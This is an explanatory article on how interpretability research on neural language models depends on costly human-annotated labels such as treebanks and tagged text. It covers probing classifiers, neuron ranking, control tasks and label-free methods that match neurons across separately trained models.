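# The cost of human annotation in interpreting neural language models, and the methods that try to avoid it

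## What human labels are used for, and what they cost

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and machine translation, this means making sense of a very large quantity of numbers that come with no descriptions. A common approach is to run the model on text in which people have marked features such as nouns or past-tense verbs, and to look for numbers that vary with the marks. These marks are called labels, and adding them to text is called annotation. Linguists made many of the labels now in use to build and test software that parses sentences, and interpretability researchers reused them. Annotation is slow and requires trained people, and most of the world's languages have very little or no annotated text. Several newer methods therefore drop the labels, postpone their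 use or have a machine produce them. How much such a method saves depends on what the labels were used for.

### From words to activations

A language model first splits a sentence such as *She fed the ducks* into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Here each word can count as one token. The model then looks up a list of numbers for each token in a table. At this point the list for *ducks* is the same as it would be in *He ducks under the beam*. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a new list for every word by mixing in some information from the other words. After a few layers, the lists for *ducks* in the two sentences differ because the surrounding words differ. The model uses the output of the last layer to make a prediction, which in most current models is a prediction of the next token.

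A representation is the whole list of numbers for one word at one layer. An activation is a single number in that list, and a neuron is a position in it, so each neuron has one activation for *She* and another for *fed*. (Some researchers use "neuron" only for the internal units of a layer.) The smaller version of BERT, a much-studied model from 2018, has twelve layers of 768 neurons, which makes 36,864 activations for these four words. The table shows invented activations for two neurons, with the labels that an annotator would give.

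| Word | Label | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | personal pronoun (PRP) | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| fed | verb, past tense (VBD) | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| the | determiner (DT) | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| ducks | plural noun (NNS) | 0.0 | 1.5 |

Neuron B seems to track a word's position in the sentence. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018) shows a real neuron of this kind as a heatmap, with red for positive activations and blue for negative ones, and a reader can see the pattern at a glance. Neuron A is harder to interpret. It might track the past tense, verbs in any tense, or words to do with food. One sentence is not enough to distinguish these possibilities, but researchers can do it with thousands of sentences in which someone has marked the tense of every verb.

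Researchers usually make that comparison with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a label from a representation. As Belinkov and Glass describe it, the researcher freezes the weights of a finished model, runs the model on annotated text, records the activations, and trains the classifier on the pairs of activations and labels. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines the probe more formally as a function from the representation of an input x at some layer to a property z, learned from a dataset of pairs (x, z). For *fed* in the example, z is VBD.

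The simplest probes are linear. Write h for the representation of a word. For each label, the probe has a list of weights w, as long as h, and a number b. It multiplies each activation in h by its weight, adds up the products, and adds b to get the score w · h + b. It then predicts the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights until the correct label usually scores highest. Belinkov and Glass describe an early case in which Shi and colleagues applied this type of probe to two translation models, English to French and English to German. The probe recovered syntactic properties of both single words and whole sentences. The lower layer kept more local detail, while abstract information about the sentence was found higher up.

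A language model can be trained without a labeled dataset because it learns to predict the next word in raw text, and the text already contains the right answer. Researchers need labels when they want to study the model.

### Three jobs for a label

In a probing experiment the same labels do three jobs, and because they do them together it is easy to take them for one.

The first use of human labels is discovery, or finding the parts of the model that matter for a property. Given text with every past-tense verb marked, a researcher can compare Neuron A's activations on those verbs with its activations on all other words, then repeat the comparison for every other neuron.

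In probing, human labels also provide names for what is found. A researcher who finds a neuron using the label VBD will call it a past-tense neuron. Without labels, someone has to read the words on which the neuron is most active and think of a description.

Finally, researchers need human labels to check whether the neuron's name is right, on text they didn't use to find the neuron. For example, *fed* is a past tense in *She fed the ducks* but a participle in *The ducks were fed*, so a careful annotator labels the first VBD and the second VBN. If Neuron A is just as active in both sentences, "past tense" is the wrong name for it.

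A method can avoid human labels in one of these jobs and still depend on them in another. It might use raw text to find groups of related neurons but need people to say what the groups are, or it might have a machine write the descriptions and use people only to test them. The account of each method below therefore covers who or what does the discovery, the naming and the checking, and what it costs.

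### Treebanks

Grammatical labels come mostly from treebanks, which are collections of sentences in which annotators have marked each sentence's grammatical structure, usually as a tree. The annotators follow an annotation scheme, a fixed list of categories with guidelines for their use.

The best-known English example is the Penn Treebank, which Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) describe in *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English*. Between 1989 and 1992, their project labelled the parts of speech in over 4.5 million words of American English, most of it newswire, and added a simplified sentence structure to more than half. The scheme has 36 labels for parts of speech and 12 for punctuation and currency symbols, fewer than the 87 basic labels in the older Brown Corpus or the 197 in one corpus of spoken English. Marcus and colleagues cut the list partly because finer categories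 tend to produce inconsistent labels. In the Brown Corpus, words such as *here* and *then* sometimes have different labels in identical contexts. They also merged categories that the sentence structure already distinguishes, such as prepositions and subordinating conjunctions. When an annotator could not decide between two labels, the scheme allowed both.

At the start of the project, they ran an experiment to find the most efficient way of working. Four annotators, all with graduate training in linguistics, first practised for 21 hours. Each then labelled four texts of 2,000 words from scratch and corrected a program's output on four others. Correcting took less than half the time and was more reliable: pairs of annotators disagreed on 4.1 percent of the words, against 7.2 percent when they worked from scratch. The project adopted correction for both parts of speech and trees. The speeds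 that Marcus and colleagues report differ greatly between tasks.

| Task | Words per hour |
|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech from scratch | about 1,400 |
| Correcting automatic part-of-speech labels | 3,000 |
| Correcting detailed trees, after three weeks | 375 |
| Correcting detailed trees, after six weeks | 475 |
| Correcting simplified trees, after three or four months | 750 to over 1,000 |
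| Proofreading finished trees for gross errors | 4,000 |

Part-of-speech tagging at 3,000 words an hour takes about 1,600 hours for one pass over the 4.9 million words in the project's final count. Annotating trees at 750 words an hour takes about 3,800 hours for one pass over the 2.9 million words that have them. These figures exclude training. Annotators learned the part-of-speech task in under a month at 15 hours a week, but they were still getting markedly faster at the trees after two months.

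These speeds influenced which labels the project required. Linguists distinguish a verb's arguments, such as *the ducks* in the example, from adjuncts, which are optional additions such as *this morning*. The annotators found it very hard to make this distinction in every case. When they were allowed to skip it in unclear cases, they annotated 150 to 200 more words an hour, so the project stopped requiring it.

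The Penn scheme is made for English, while Universal Dependencies, a community project with over 600 contributors, offers one scheme for all languages. It has 17 parts of speech, features such as tense and number, and a link from each word to its head, the word it depends on. In *She fed the ducks*, *fed* is the head of the sentence. *She* attaches to it as subject and *ducks* as object, and *the* attaches to *ducks*.

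Few annotation projects publish what they paid, but *AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026) reports its annotators' fees for a close variant of this scheme. The project built treebanks for nine African languages, each with a coordinator and two annotators, all native speakers, and paid every annotator US$750. The two annotators' fees come to about one dollar a sentence for Swahili (1,491 sentences) and a little over three dollars a sentence for isiXhosa (464 sentences). The true cost is higher, because these figures leave out the coordinators' pay, the training sessions and the time of the linguists who ran the project.

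Part of the money spent on annotation pays for discussion of hard cases. The Efik team split the single word *emetem*, "you had cooked it", into a pronoun, a tense marker and a verb root, each with its own label, whereas the isiXhosa team kept equally complex verbs whole. In Kinyarwanda, *gukora* can be a verb, "to do", or a noun, "the act of doing". When two people labelled the same sentences independently, they agreed on the part of speech for 97 percent of the words in Runyankore but only 82 percent in Yorùbá (on a sample of 110 sentences). Each team then settled its differences by discussion, so the finished treebanks record only the agreed answer for each word.

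### Automatic taggers

Interpretability researchers rarely pay these sums. They can download a treebank, or run a tagger, a program that assigns part-of-speech labels automatically, on as much text as they need. spaCy, a popular open-source library, includes taggers that label a million words in minutes at almost no cost.

The tags are free only because someone else has paid for the annotation behind them. A tagger is a model trained on text that people labelled. spaCy's English taggers, for example, were trained on OntoNotes, a corpus annotated by hand in the Penn tradition. UDPipe, another widely used tool, also depends on labelled text. The Czech repository LINDAT/CLARIAH-CZ distributes UDPipe models for 61 languages and describes them as made solely from Universal Dependencies data, in a release that covered 90 languages. This approach can't produce a tagger for a language that has no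 treebank.

When annotators correct a program's output, the program has often learned from earlier human labels. The Penn annotators corrected the output of a program that had learned from the Brown Corpus, an earlier hand-labelled corpus. For one of the Czech treebanks in Universal Dependencies, a collection of nineteenth-century poetry, people corrected the output of a parser that had learned from another Czech treebank.

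A probe trained on a tagger's output also learns from the tagger's errors. When Buzaaba and colleagues trained taggers on their new treebanks, the best one labelled 90.6 percent of words correctly on average over the nine languages, and 84.9 percent in Efik. If a probe were trained on those Efik tags, about one in seven of its labels would be wrong.

### Which languages have labels

Universal Dependencies began in January 2015 with ten treebanks in ten languages. By November 2025, it had 339 treebanks in 186 languages, according to the release list on its page *Download UD treebanks*. The May 2026 release contains 2.3 million sentences and 37.4 million tokens, according to the catalogue entry for *Universal Dependencies 2.18* (Zeman, 2026).

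The 186 languages with a treebank equal 2.6 percent of the world's 7,170 living languages, a count that The Indian Express takes from the reference work Ethnologue in *Top 10 countries with most spoken languages in the world*. The share of living languages with a treebank must be lower, since the 186 include Akkadian, Avestan and other languages that died out long ago. The count of living languages is generous, though. Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026) explains that it includes languages nobody speaks as a mother tongue any more, provided a community still identifies with them.

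Coverage is also uneven among the 186 languages. Fewer than 15 are African or African-based, although Buzaaba and colleagues estimate that Africa accounts for nearly a third of the world's linguistic diversity. One treebank of Swiss German dialects has 100 sentences, and the Chechen treebank has 3,160 tokens, about the length of a magazine article. *How Much Does Corpus Choice Change Dependency-Distance Estimates?* (Chen, 2026) found 38 languages with two sizeable treebanks from separate sources, 24 of them Indo-European. These treebanks ranged from 774 usable sentences to more than 175,000.

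Chen then compared treebanks of the same language by the average distance between a word and its head. In *She fed the ducks*, *She* and *the* are one word from their heads and *ducks* is two words from *fed*, so the average is 4/3. Chen ranked the 38 languages by this average, using one treebank for each. Switching each language to another treebank reversed the order of nearly 40 percent of the language pairs. The reversals may come from differences between the treebanks rather than from the languages themselves, since most of the paired treebanks differ in genre, period or some other respect, and only three pairs matched on everything Chen checked. A language whose only treebank contains news reports counts toward the total of 186, but its labels may represent little besides news reports.

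## Finding neurons with tagged text

A probe that reads a whole representation can show that information about tense is somewhere among hundreds of activations, but it doesn't show where. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, narrowed the search to single neurons by examining the weights that a trained probe gives them. They called this Linguistic Correlation Analysis. It relies on labels for discovery, naming and checking alike, which makes it a good baseline for methods that use fewer. (The same paper also describes a way to rank neurons without labels, by comparing separately trained models.)

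### From tags to a ranking of neurons

Dalvi and colleagues studied translation models and language models that were both LSTMs, networks that process a sentence one word at a time. Transformers such as BERT have since largely replaced LSTMs. The part of the translation model that processes the source sentence has 2,000 neurons.

To get labels, the researchers took 20,000 sentences from the translation data and ran standard taggers on them, one each for English, French and German. They used another 4,000 sentences as a test set. For semantic tags, which mark categories such as locations and months, they used an existing annotated corpus that covers only English.

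They then ran the model on the tagged sentences and recorded the activations for each word. Write zᵢ for the activations of word i, and θₗ for the probe's list of weights for label l. The probe is a logistic regression, which turns the scores of the labels into probabilities:

P(l | word i) = exp(θₗ · zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(θₖ · zᵢ)

The sum runs over all labels k. Training looks for the weights that make the following loss as small as possible:

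Loss = −Σᵢ log P(correct label | word i) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first term is larger when the probe gives the correct label a lower probability. The other two terms are penalties on the weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of these penalties.

The λ₁ term, the L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of the weights. Lowering a weight from 0.1 to 0 reduces this penalty as much as lowering another from 1.1 to 1.0, so weights that contribute little shrink to zero and the probe relies on few neurons. The λ₂ term, the L2 penalty, adds up the squares of the weights, so large weights increase it disproportionately. If two neurons always have the same activation, the probe makes the same predictions whether it gives one of them a weight of 1 and the other 0, or each a weight of 0.5. The L1 penalty is 1 either way, but the L2 penalty is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so adding it makes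 the probe more likely to keep both neurons. With L1 alone, the probe might drop one of the pair, and the researcher would miss it. The combination of the two penalties is known as an elastic net.

Dalvi and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 and settled on 0.00001 for both penalties. With that setting, accuracy on English parts of speech fell only from 94.0 percent without penalties to 93.4 percent. An L1 penalty a hundred times stronger cut it to 82.8 percent.

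The last step ranks the neurons by weight. Suppose a model has five neurons, and the probe's weights for the past-tense label VBD are 1.0, −0.1, −0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The sign doesn't matter, since a neuron that drops on every past-tense verb is as useful to the probe as one that rises. The absolute values add up to 2.0. The first neuron accounts for half of that, so it is enough to reach a cut-off of 25 percent, while a cut-off of 75 percent also requires the third neuron. To rank neurons across all tags, the algorithm first collects the neurons required to reach one percent of the total weight for each tag, then raises the percentage step by step. Neurons collected earlier rank higher.

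Weight is an imperfect measure of importance, because a neuron whose activations are ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of such methods, points out that the variance of neurons differs strikingly from layer to layer, which is a problem for linear probes in particular.

### Accuracy against a simple guess

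Many words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe can score well without revealing much about the model. Dalvi and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a baseline that doesn't use the model. It gives each word its most frequent tag, and gives unknown words the most common tag overall. The table shows the percentage of words that each approach labelled correctly.

| Property | Most frequent tag | Translation model | Language model |
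|---|---|---|---|
| English parts of speech | 91.6 | 93.5 | 92.9 |
| English semantic tags | 84.2 | 90.1 | 86.0 |
| French parts of speech | 92.8 | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| French morphology | 89.5 | 88.0 | 90.1 |
| German parts of speech | 89.3 | 93.6 | 92.3 |
| German morphology | 83.7 | 87.3 | 86.5 |

The translation model's probe avoids less than a quarter of the baseline's errors on English parts of speech and more than a third on semantic tags.

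The language model's probe scored below the baseline on French parts of speech. Dalvi and colleagues mention this as the only exception, but the table has a second one, French morphology in the translation model. In both cases, a list of words with their usual tags is more accurate than the probe, so the probe's weights are weak evidence about which neurons matter.

### Switching neurons off

To test the ranking, Dalvi and colleagues kept only the neurons at the top or the bottom of the list and set all other activations to zero. They did this first with the probe as it was, and then trained a new probe on the remaining neurons. These are the results for English parts of speech in the translation model:

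| Neurons kept | Accuracy of the original probe | Accuracy of a new probe |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Top 10 percent | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10 percent | 15.8 | 80.6 |
| Top 20 percent | 84.1 | 91.2 |
| Bottom 20 percent | 21.5 | 87.2 |

The large gaps in the first column are expected, because the ranking comes from the original probe's weights and that probe loses accuracy without the neurons it weights most heavily. The new probes are a better test. They are still more accurate with the top neurons than with the bottom ones, but the bottom 10 percent are enough for 80.6 percent accuracy, so much of the information is available throughout the network. Even with the top 20 percent, the new probes fall slightly short of the most-frequent-tag baseline's 91.6 percent.

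The ranking made more difference in the language models. Averaged over the properties, new probes using the top 10 percent of neurons beat those using the bottom 10 percent by 25.5 points, compared with 12.8 points in the translation models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models spread information more widely, but add that the difference may come from the models' design, since the translation models process sentences in both directions and the language models in only one.

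They also switched off neurons in the translation model itself, following the ranking for English parts of speech. Translations got worse, but less than when they followed the label-free ranking, which suggests that a neuron can matter for a linguistic category without mattering much for translation.

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to BERT and three other models, with part-of-speech labels from the Penn Treebank. Using 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons, they got 95.9 percent of the tags right, against 96.0 percent with all of them. With the top 20 percent of neurons, they got 90.2 percent of part-of-speech tags right, against 28.5 percent with a random 20 percent. On supertags, which describe a word's syntactic role in detail, the figures were 75.1 and 71.1 percent, so the ranking was barely better than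 random selection.

Durrani and colleagues chose λ₁ and λ₂ with an automatic search because they found manual selection "cumbersome and error-prone". The search scores settings higher if they widen the gap between top and bottom neurons, so a wide gap in the final results is partly a product of the search, and the comparison with random neurons is more convincing.

### How many neurons a word class needs

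The ranking also lets researchers count the neurons behind each tag. Using the cut-off of 25 percent of the weight, Dalvi and colleagues found several dozen neurons each for nouns, verbs and adjectives, which are open classes that keep gaining new words. They found far fewer for closed classes, which have a small, fixed membership. Words such as *when* and *where* had under ten, and the months of the year had just a couple. Locations, an open category among the semantic tags, had many. Durrani and colleagues saw a similar pattern in BERT and the other models, where interjections had fewer neurons than plural proper nouns.

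Related tags shared neurons. All adjective forms had some neurons in common, while comparatives and superlatives also had neurons of their own. For French verbs, one neuron for the future tense corresponded to several neurons for finer categories, such as the third-person singular future.

The exact counts depend on the researchers' settings. A stronger L1 penalty leaves fewer neurons with nonzero weight, and a higher cut-off counts more of them. The contrast between months and nouns is more reliable than either count, because the same settings apply to both.

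Some neurons are easy to interpret. Neuron 1902 is strongly positive on third-person present-tense verbs, such as *supports*, and strongly negative on past-tense forms, such as *misappropriated*. Neuron 1925 seems to respond to months. Nine of the ten words that activate it most are months, such as *August* and *July*, but the tenth is *presidential*.

### What labels leave out

An analysis based on month labels can only count *presidential* as a mistake. It can't detect what the word has in common with *August* in this model, because that has no label. Belinkov treats this as a built-in limit of probing, because researchers must choose a property before they start, usually one they expect to matter for the model's task, and this can bias their conclusions. He mentions one attempt to loosen the restriction. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) had a probe learn its own subdivisions of a labelled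 category, though the method still needs labels to start from. Some of the subdivisions matched known properties, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, and others were new.

Belinkov also notes that researchers depend on existing datasets, which are often in English and cover only certain properties. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) supports this with a review of 337 articles on syntactic knowledge in transformer language models. English was the only language studied in 69 percent of the articles and was included in 91 percent. Most of the work concerned parts of speech, agreement, word order and sentence structure, which existing software handles relatively easily, especially in English. Negation, ellipsis and what pronouns refer to received much less attention.

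Graichen and colleagues checked the outcomes of 147 studies that used probes, and 85 percent reported recovering the syntactic information they were looking for. Because probes don't often fail, researchers learn less from them about what a model lacks, and the choice of properties matters more. The success rate was much the same for all kinds of syntax, although tests of the models' output show that they handle some kinds clearly better than others. Journals and conferences favour positive results, which may explain part of the high success rate.

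Besides new labels, probes need carefully chosen data, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with the property of being a politician. If the dataset contains only names of people, some of them politicians, a probe may pick out a neuron that responds to anything political, including "The Democratic Party". If it contains politicians' names and random words, the probe may pick out a neuron that responds to people in general. The labels are correct in both datasets, but they also match a property other than the intended one.

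Even for a property as familiar as tense, two reasonable procedures can give different labels. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, labelled sentences as present or past with a parser and a few rules. When they applied this procedure to an established probing dataset, it matched the existing labels for only 89 percent of the sentences. (Their main finding was that a model may encode tense even when its task has no use for it.)

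### Memorised labels

A probe can also score well by memorising which tag goes with which word. It then needs nothing from the representation except the identity of the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn so that each tag was about as common as in the real data. The word *ducks* might get the tag for a comma, and it would keep that tag in both *She fed the ducks* and *He ducks under the beam*. Context and grammar are no help with such a task, so a probe can only learn it word by word. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task, and use it to define the selectivity of a probe:

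selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the control task

They tested several probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with part-of-speech labels from the Penn Treebank.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

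The first two probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the second can learn random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on, a probe with a hidden layer got 92.3 percent of the real links right and 93.0 percent of the random ones. Shrinking the hidden layer helped keep probes from fitting random labels, as did training on fewer sentences in the part-of-speech task. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably help.

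Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), and earlier studies had taken such differences to mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may only make it easier to identify each word.

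Linguistic Correlation Analysis uses a linear probe, the more selective kind, but often gives it the activations of every layer at once. Durrani and colleagues measured how this affects selectivity in BERT. With all 9,984 neurons, selectivity on parts of speech was 14.5, which means the probe got about 82 percent of the random tags right. With the top 400 neurons, selectivity rose to 31.7 and accuracy on the real tags hardly changed. This is a good reason to rank neurons and then train a new probe on the best ones.

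*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes an assumption behind selectivity, that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Its prompt-based probe got 74.5 percent of them right, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. Hewitt and Liang's figures support the objection. The same kind of linear probe learned 71.2 percent of the random tags from ELMo's first layer and 65.2 percent from its second, so the representation must also affect the result. Belinkov adds that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences.

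Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring effort instead, as the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. The message is longer when the probe has to memorise many individual words than when a simple rule gets most labels right. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers got 97.5 percent of the real tags and 91.9 percent of the random ones right, but the message took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. In their tests this measure stayed stable when they changed the size of the probe, whereas selectivity depends heavily on it. Selectivity is still used, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, presents it as the baseline check on a probe.

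### The case for labels

Labels also let a researcher test the name given to a neuron and measure how far off it is, an advantage that is hard to replace. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 past-tense verbs, and Neuron A is active on 900 of them and on 600 participles. Its recall, the share of past-tense verbs on which it is active, is 90 percent. Its precision, the share of its activations that are on past-tense verbs, is 900 out of 1,500, or 60 percent.

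Gurnee and colleagues use precision and recall to work out what is wrong with a neuron's description. High recall with low precision means that the neuron responds to something broader than the label, or to several unrelated things. High precision with low recall suggests that it responds to something narrower, such as French nouns when the label is French text. The same labelled dataset can also be used on any number of models. Gurnee and colleagues tested over 100 properties on seven models, the largest about 100 times the size of the smallest, and could compare the results because the labels were the same. This spreads the cost of annotation over many experiments, but only for properties that someone has already labelled.

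### Labels in 2026

Researchers who want to study a new property can have a chatbot do the first round of labelling. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) studied whether BERT represents four elements of a story: character, time, space and causality. No treebank marks these, so they wrote a codebook with definitions and examples and used it to prompt ChatGPT to label the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice*. They still had to check all 5,088 tokens by hand, sentence by sentence, and discuss the doubtful ones.

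Bei and colleagues report that the labels were still inconsistent after checking. The word *for* is labelled as causality in "what an establishment it would be for one of them" but not in "What a fine thing for our girls". The phrase "into the neighbourhood" is sometimes treated as one unit and sometimes as several.

Bei and colleagues' linear probe labelled 94 percent of the test tokens correctly. For comparison, they trained a second probe on random numbers instead of BERT's activations, and it reached 47 percent. This is a weak baseline, because 70.1 percent of the tokens are labelled "others" and always giving that answer would beat the second probe. The comparison also differs from Hewitt and Liang's control task, which randomises the labels and keeps the representations unchanged. Random numbers carry no information about which word they belong to, so the result can't rule out that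 the main probe memorised words. Pronouns make up 60 percent of the character tokens, and a probe that learned to recognise *he* and *she* would already do well on them. Bei and colleagues plan to test how well parts of speech alone predict the labels.

Some labels have very few examples. Causality has only 25 tokens in the whole dataset. They come from seven different words, and *for* and *therefore* account for 17 of the tokens. The probe was trained on 17 causality tokens and tested on the other eight. It found six of the eight and wrongly marked six other tokens as causal.

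Bei and colleagues also grouped BERT's representations of the story elements without using the labels. The groups matched the four categories barely better than chance, and 11 of the 12 consisted mainly of character tokens. None corresponded to space or causality. Someone starting from these groups would probably not have arrived at the four categories.

A language model can also write the examples. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) describes probes for four concepts, trained on pairs of generated examples with matching sentence structure so that the structure would not reveal the label. Each concept still required manual annotation, and the paper leaves full automation for future work.

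## Ranking neurons by agreement between separately trained models

A ranking based on part-of-speech tags can't reveal a neuron for a property that nobody has tagged. In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for important neurons without "costly external supervision" (in practice, labels). They borrowed the idea from image recognition research that models trained separately on the same kind of task should learn similar properties, so an important neuron in one model should have close counterparts in the others. The method needs several models and some ordinary text.

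### Matching neurons across models

Neurons have no fixed order across models because training starts from random weights. If two models both develop a past-tense neuron, it may be number 12 in one and number 340 in the other. Bau and colleagues therefore ran all their models on the same text and compared every neuron in each model with every neuron in the others.

Bau and colleagues measured similarity with the Pearson correlation, written ρ, which ranges from −1 to 1. In the earlier example, Neuron A had activations of −0.2, 2.4, 0.1 and 0.0 on the words *She fed the ducks*. A neuron in another model with activations of −0.4, 4.8, 0.2 and 0.0 would have a correlation of 1 with Neuron A, because the two rise and fall together and differ only in scale. If the second neuron's signs were all reversed, the correlation would be −1. They used the absolute value, so both cases count as equally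 similar.

Each neuron i of the studied model has a best match in each of the other models. Two of the four rankings differ only in which of these matches they count:

MaxCorr(i) = maxₘ maxⱼ |ρ(i, jₘ)|

MinCorr(i) = minₘ maxⱼ |ρ(i, jₘ)|

Here m runs over the other models, and jₘ over the neurons of model m. MaxCorr is the correlation with the best match in any other model, so one similar neuron in one other model is enough for a high score. MinCorr finds the best match in each other model and takes the lowest of those correlations, so a neuron scores high only if every other model has a similar neuron. Suppose there are three models, and Neurons A and B from the earlier example belong to the first.

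| | Best match in model 2 | Best match in model 3 | MaxCorr | MinCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Neuron B | 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

Neuron A ranks first under MaxCorr and Neuron B under MinCorr.

Both scores compare single neurons, so they can miss information that another model divides among several. Suppose Neuron A's activation always equals the sum of two neurons in model 2, which vary independently and by the same amount. Its correlation with each of them is only about 0.71, although the two together predict it perfectly. Regression ranking allows for this. It fits a linear regression that predicts the neuron from all the activations of another model, and neurons with the smallest mean squared error rank highest. (A neuron that hardly varies also has a small error, so the score is only fair if the neurons vary on a similar scale.)

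The fourth method, SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), ranks directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, rather than single neurons in either model. It first reduces each model's representations to the directions that account for 99 percent of their variance. It then finds the pair of directions, one from each model, that correlate most strongly, then the next such pair, and so on.

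### Switching off the shared neurons

Bau and colleagues trained 18 models on United Nations documents. Fifteen translated English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish, with three models for each language. The other three were auto-encoders, which learn to reproduce their English input. The three models in each group learned from different sets of 500,000 sentences. All 18 were LSTMs, and the analysis covered the 500 neurons in the top layer of each model's encoder, the part that processes the English sentence.

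To test the rankings, the researchers let the encoder process a sentence, set some of its neurons to zero for every word, and had the rest of the model translate from what was left. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. If the human version is *She fed the ducks* and the machine produces *She fed the duck*, three of the machine's four words match, as do two of its three word pairs and one of its two runs of three words, but the full run of four does not. Over a whole test set, BLEU combines these shares into a score from 0 to 100 and lowers it if the translations are too short.

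In an English–Spanish model, erasing the top 10 percent of neurons (50 of them) as ranked by MaxCorr, MinCorr or regression lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, compared with only 2 to 3 points for the bottom 10 percent. Removing just five SVCCA directions lowered it by 15 points, but a direction can involve all 500 neurons, so removing it can change every activation. The result therefore doesn't make SVCCA a better way to find neurons.

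The test uses no linguistic labels, but BLEU requires human translations. They cost nothing here because the United Nations had already translated its documents, and the models could not have been trained without such translations anyway. For language models, researchers can instead use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word and requires only raw text.

Dalvi's team, which shared several members with Bau's, tested a version of MaxCorr on translation models and language models, with three models per task. Erasing the top 50 of 2,000 neurons lowered the translation models' scores by 15 to 20 BLEU points, compared with half a point for the bottom 50. Erasing top-ranked neurons also raised the language models' perplexity much more than erasing bottom-ranked ones. The team's formula leaves out the absolute value, so a neuron whose only counterparts are negatively correlated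 with it would rank low.

They also compared this method with rankings that need only one model and much less compute. These order neurons by how much their activations vary, or by how far they lie from the average. Fewer than 10 percent of the top 50 neurons in these rankings were also in the cross-model top 50, and erasing the top neurons from the single-model rankings did less damage. This is good evidence that agreement between models provides information that simple statistics of one model don't.

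Setting a neuron to zero isn't always the same as removing its information, though. Dalvi and colleagues show position neurons, one of which is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, near zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end. Setting that neuron to zero gives the rest of the model the mid-sentence value for every word, and some of the damage may come from this wrong value.

### What the shared neurons respond to

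Many of the top neurons tracked a word's position in the sentence or which word it was. Bau and colleagues measured this by the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that could be explained by the word's position or identity. If a neuron always had the same activation at a given position, whatever the word, position would explain 100 percent of its variance. Position explained 92 percent for neuron 464 in the English–Spanish model.

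The table uses figures from their catalogue for the top 20 neurons or directions under each ranking. It counts those for which position explains at least half of the variance, and those for which word identity does.

| Ranking | Position | Word identity | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxCorr | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| MinCorr | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Regression | 7 | 13 | 0 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 18 | 1 |

Information about position dominates the MinCorr ranking, probably because every model needs this information whatever its target language, and can represent it with a few neurons. Word identity dominates the two rankings that combine neurons. Bau and colleagues infer that models spread information about a word over many neurons because a word has many properties.

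The seven MaxCorr neurons in the last column are the most useful for someone interested in grammar. Three of them mark the beginnings or insides of noun phrases. The other four respond to text in parentheses or quotation marks, to dates, to verbs with their auxiliaries, and to the few words after *and* or *or*. None of these patterns can be identified from a single word, so the encoder must have used context to detect them.

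Working without labels can help even with neurons that track position or word identity, though these are less interesting findings. Neuron 260 is most active on *and*, *or*, *well* and *addition*. Part-of-speech tags label *well* an adverb and *addition* a noun, so under a probe trained on such tags, both would count as errors in a conjunction neuron. But in United Nations prose, these words are often part of *as well as* and *in addition to*, which function like *and*.

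Another neuron is strongly active on numbers that open a sentence, such as the "31." at the start of a paragraph in a resolution, but not on other opening words or on numbers later in the sentence. Bau and colleagues think it would have been hard to design a labelled task for this behaviour without knowing what to look for. The Penn Treebank does have a similar label, a tag for the numbers and letters that mark items in a list, but the ranking let researchers find the neuron without first choosing that property.

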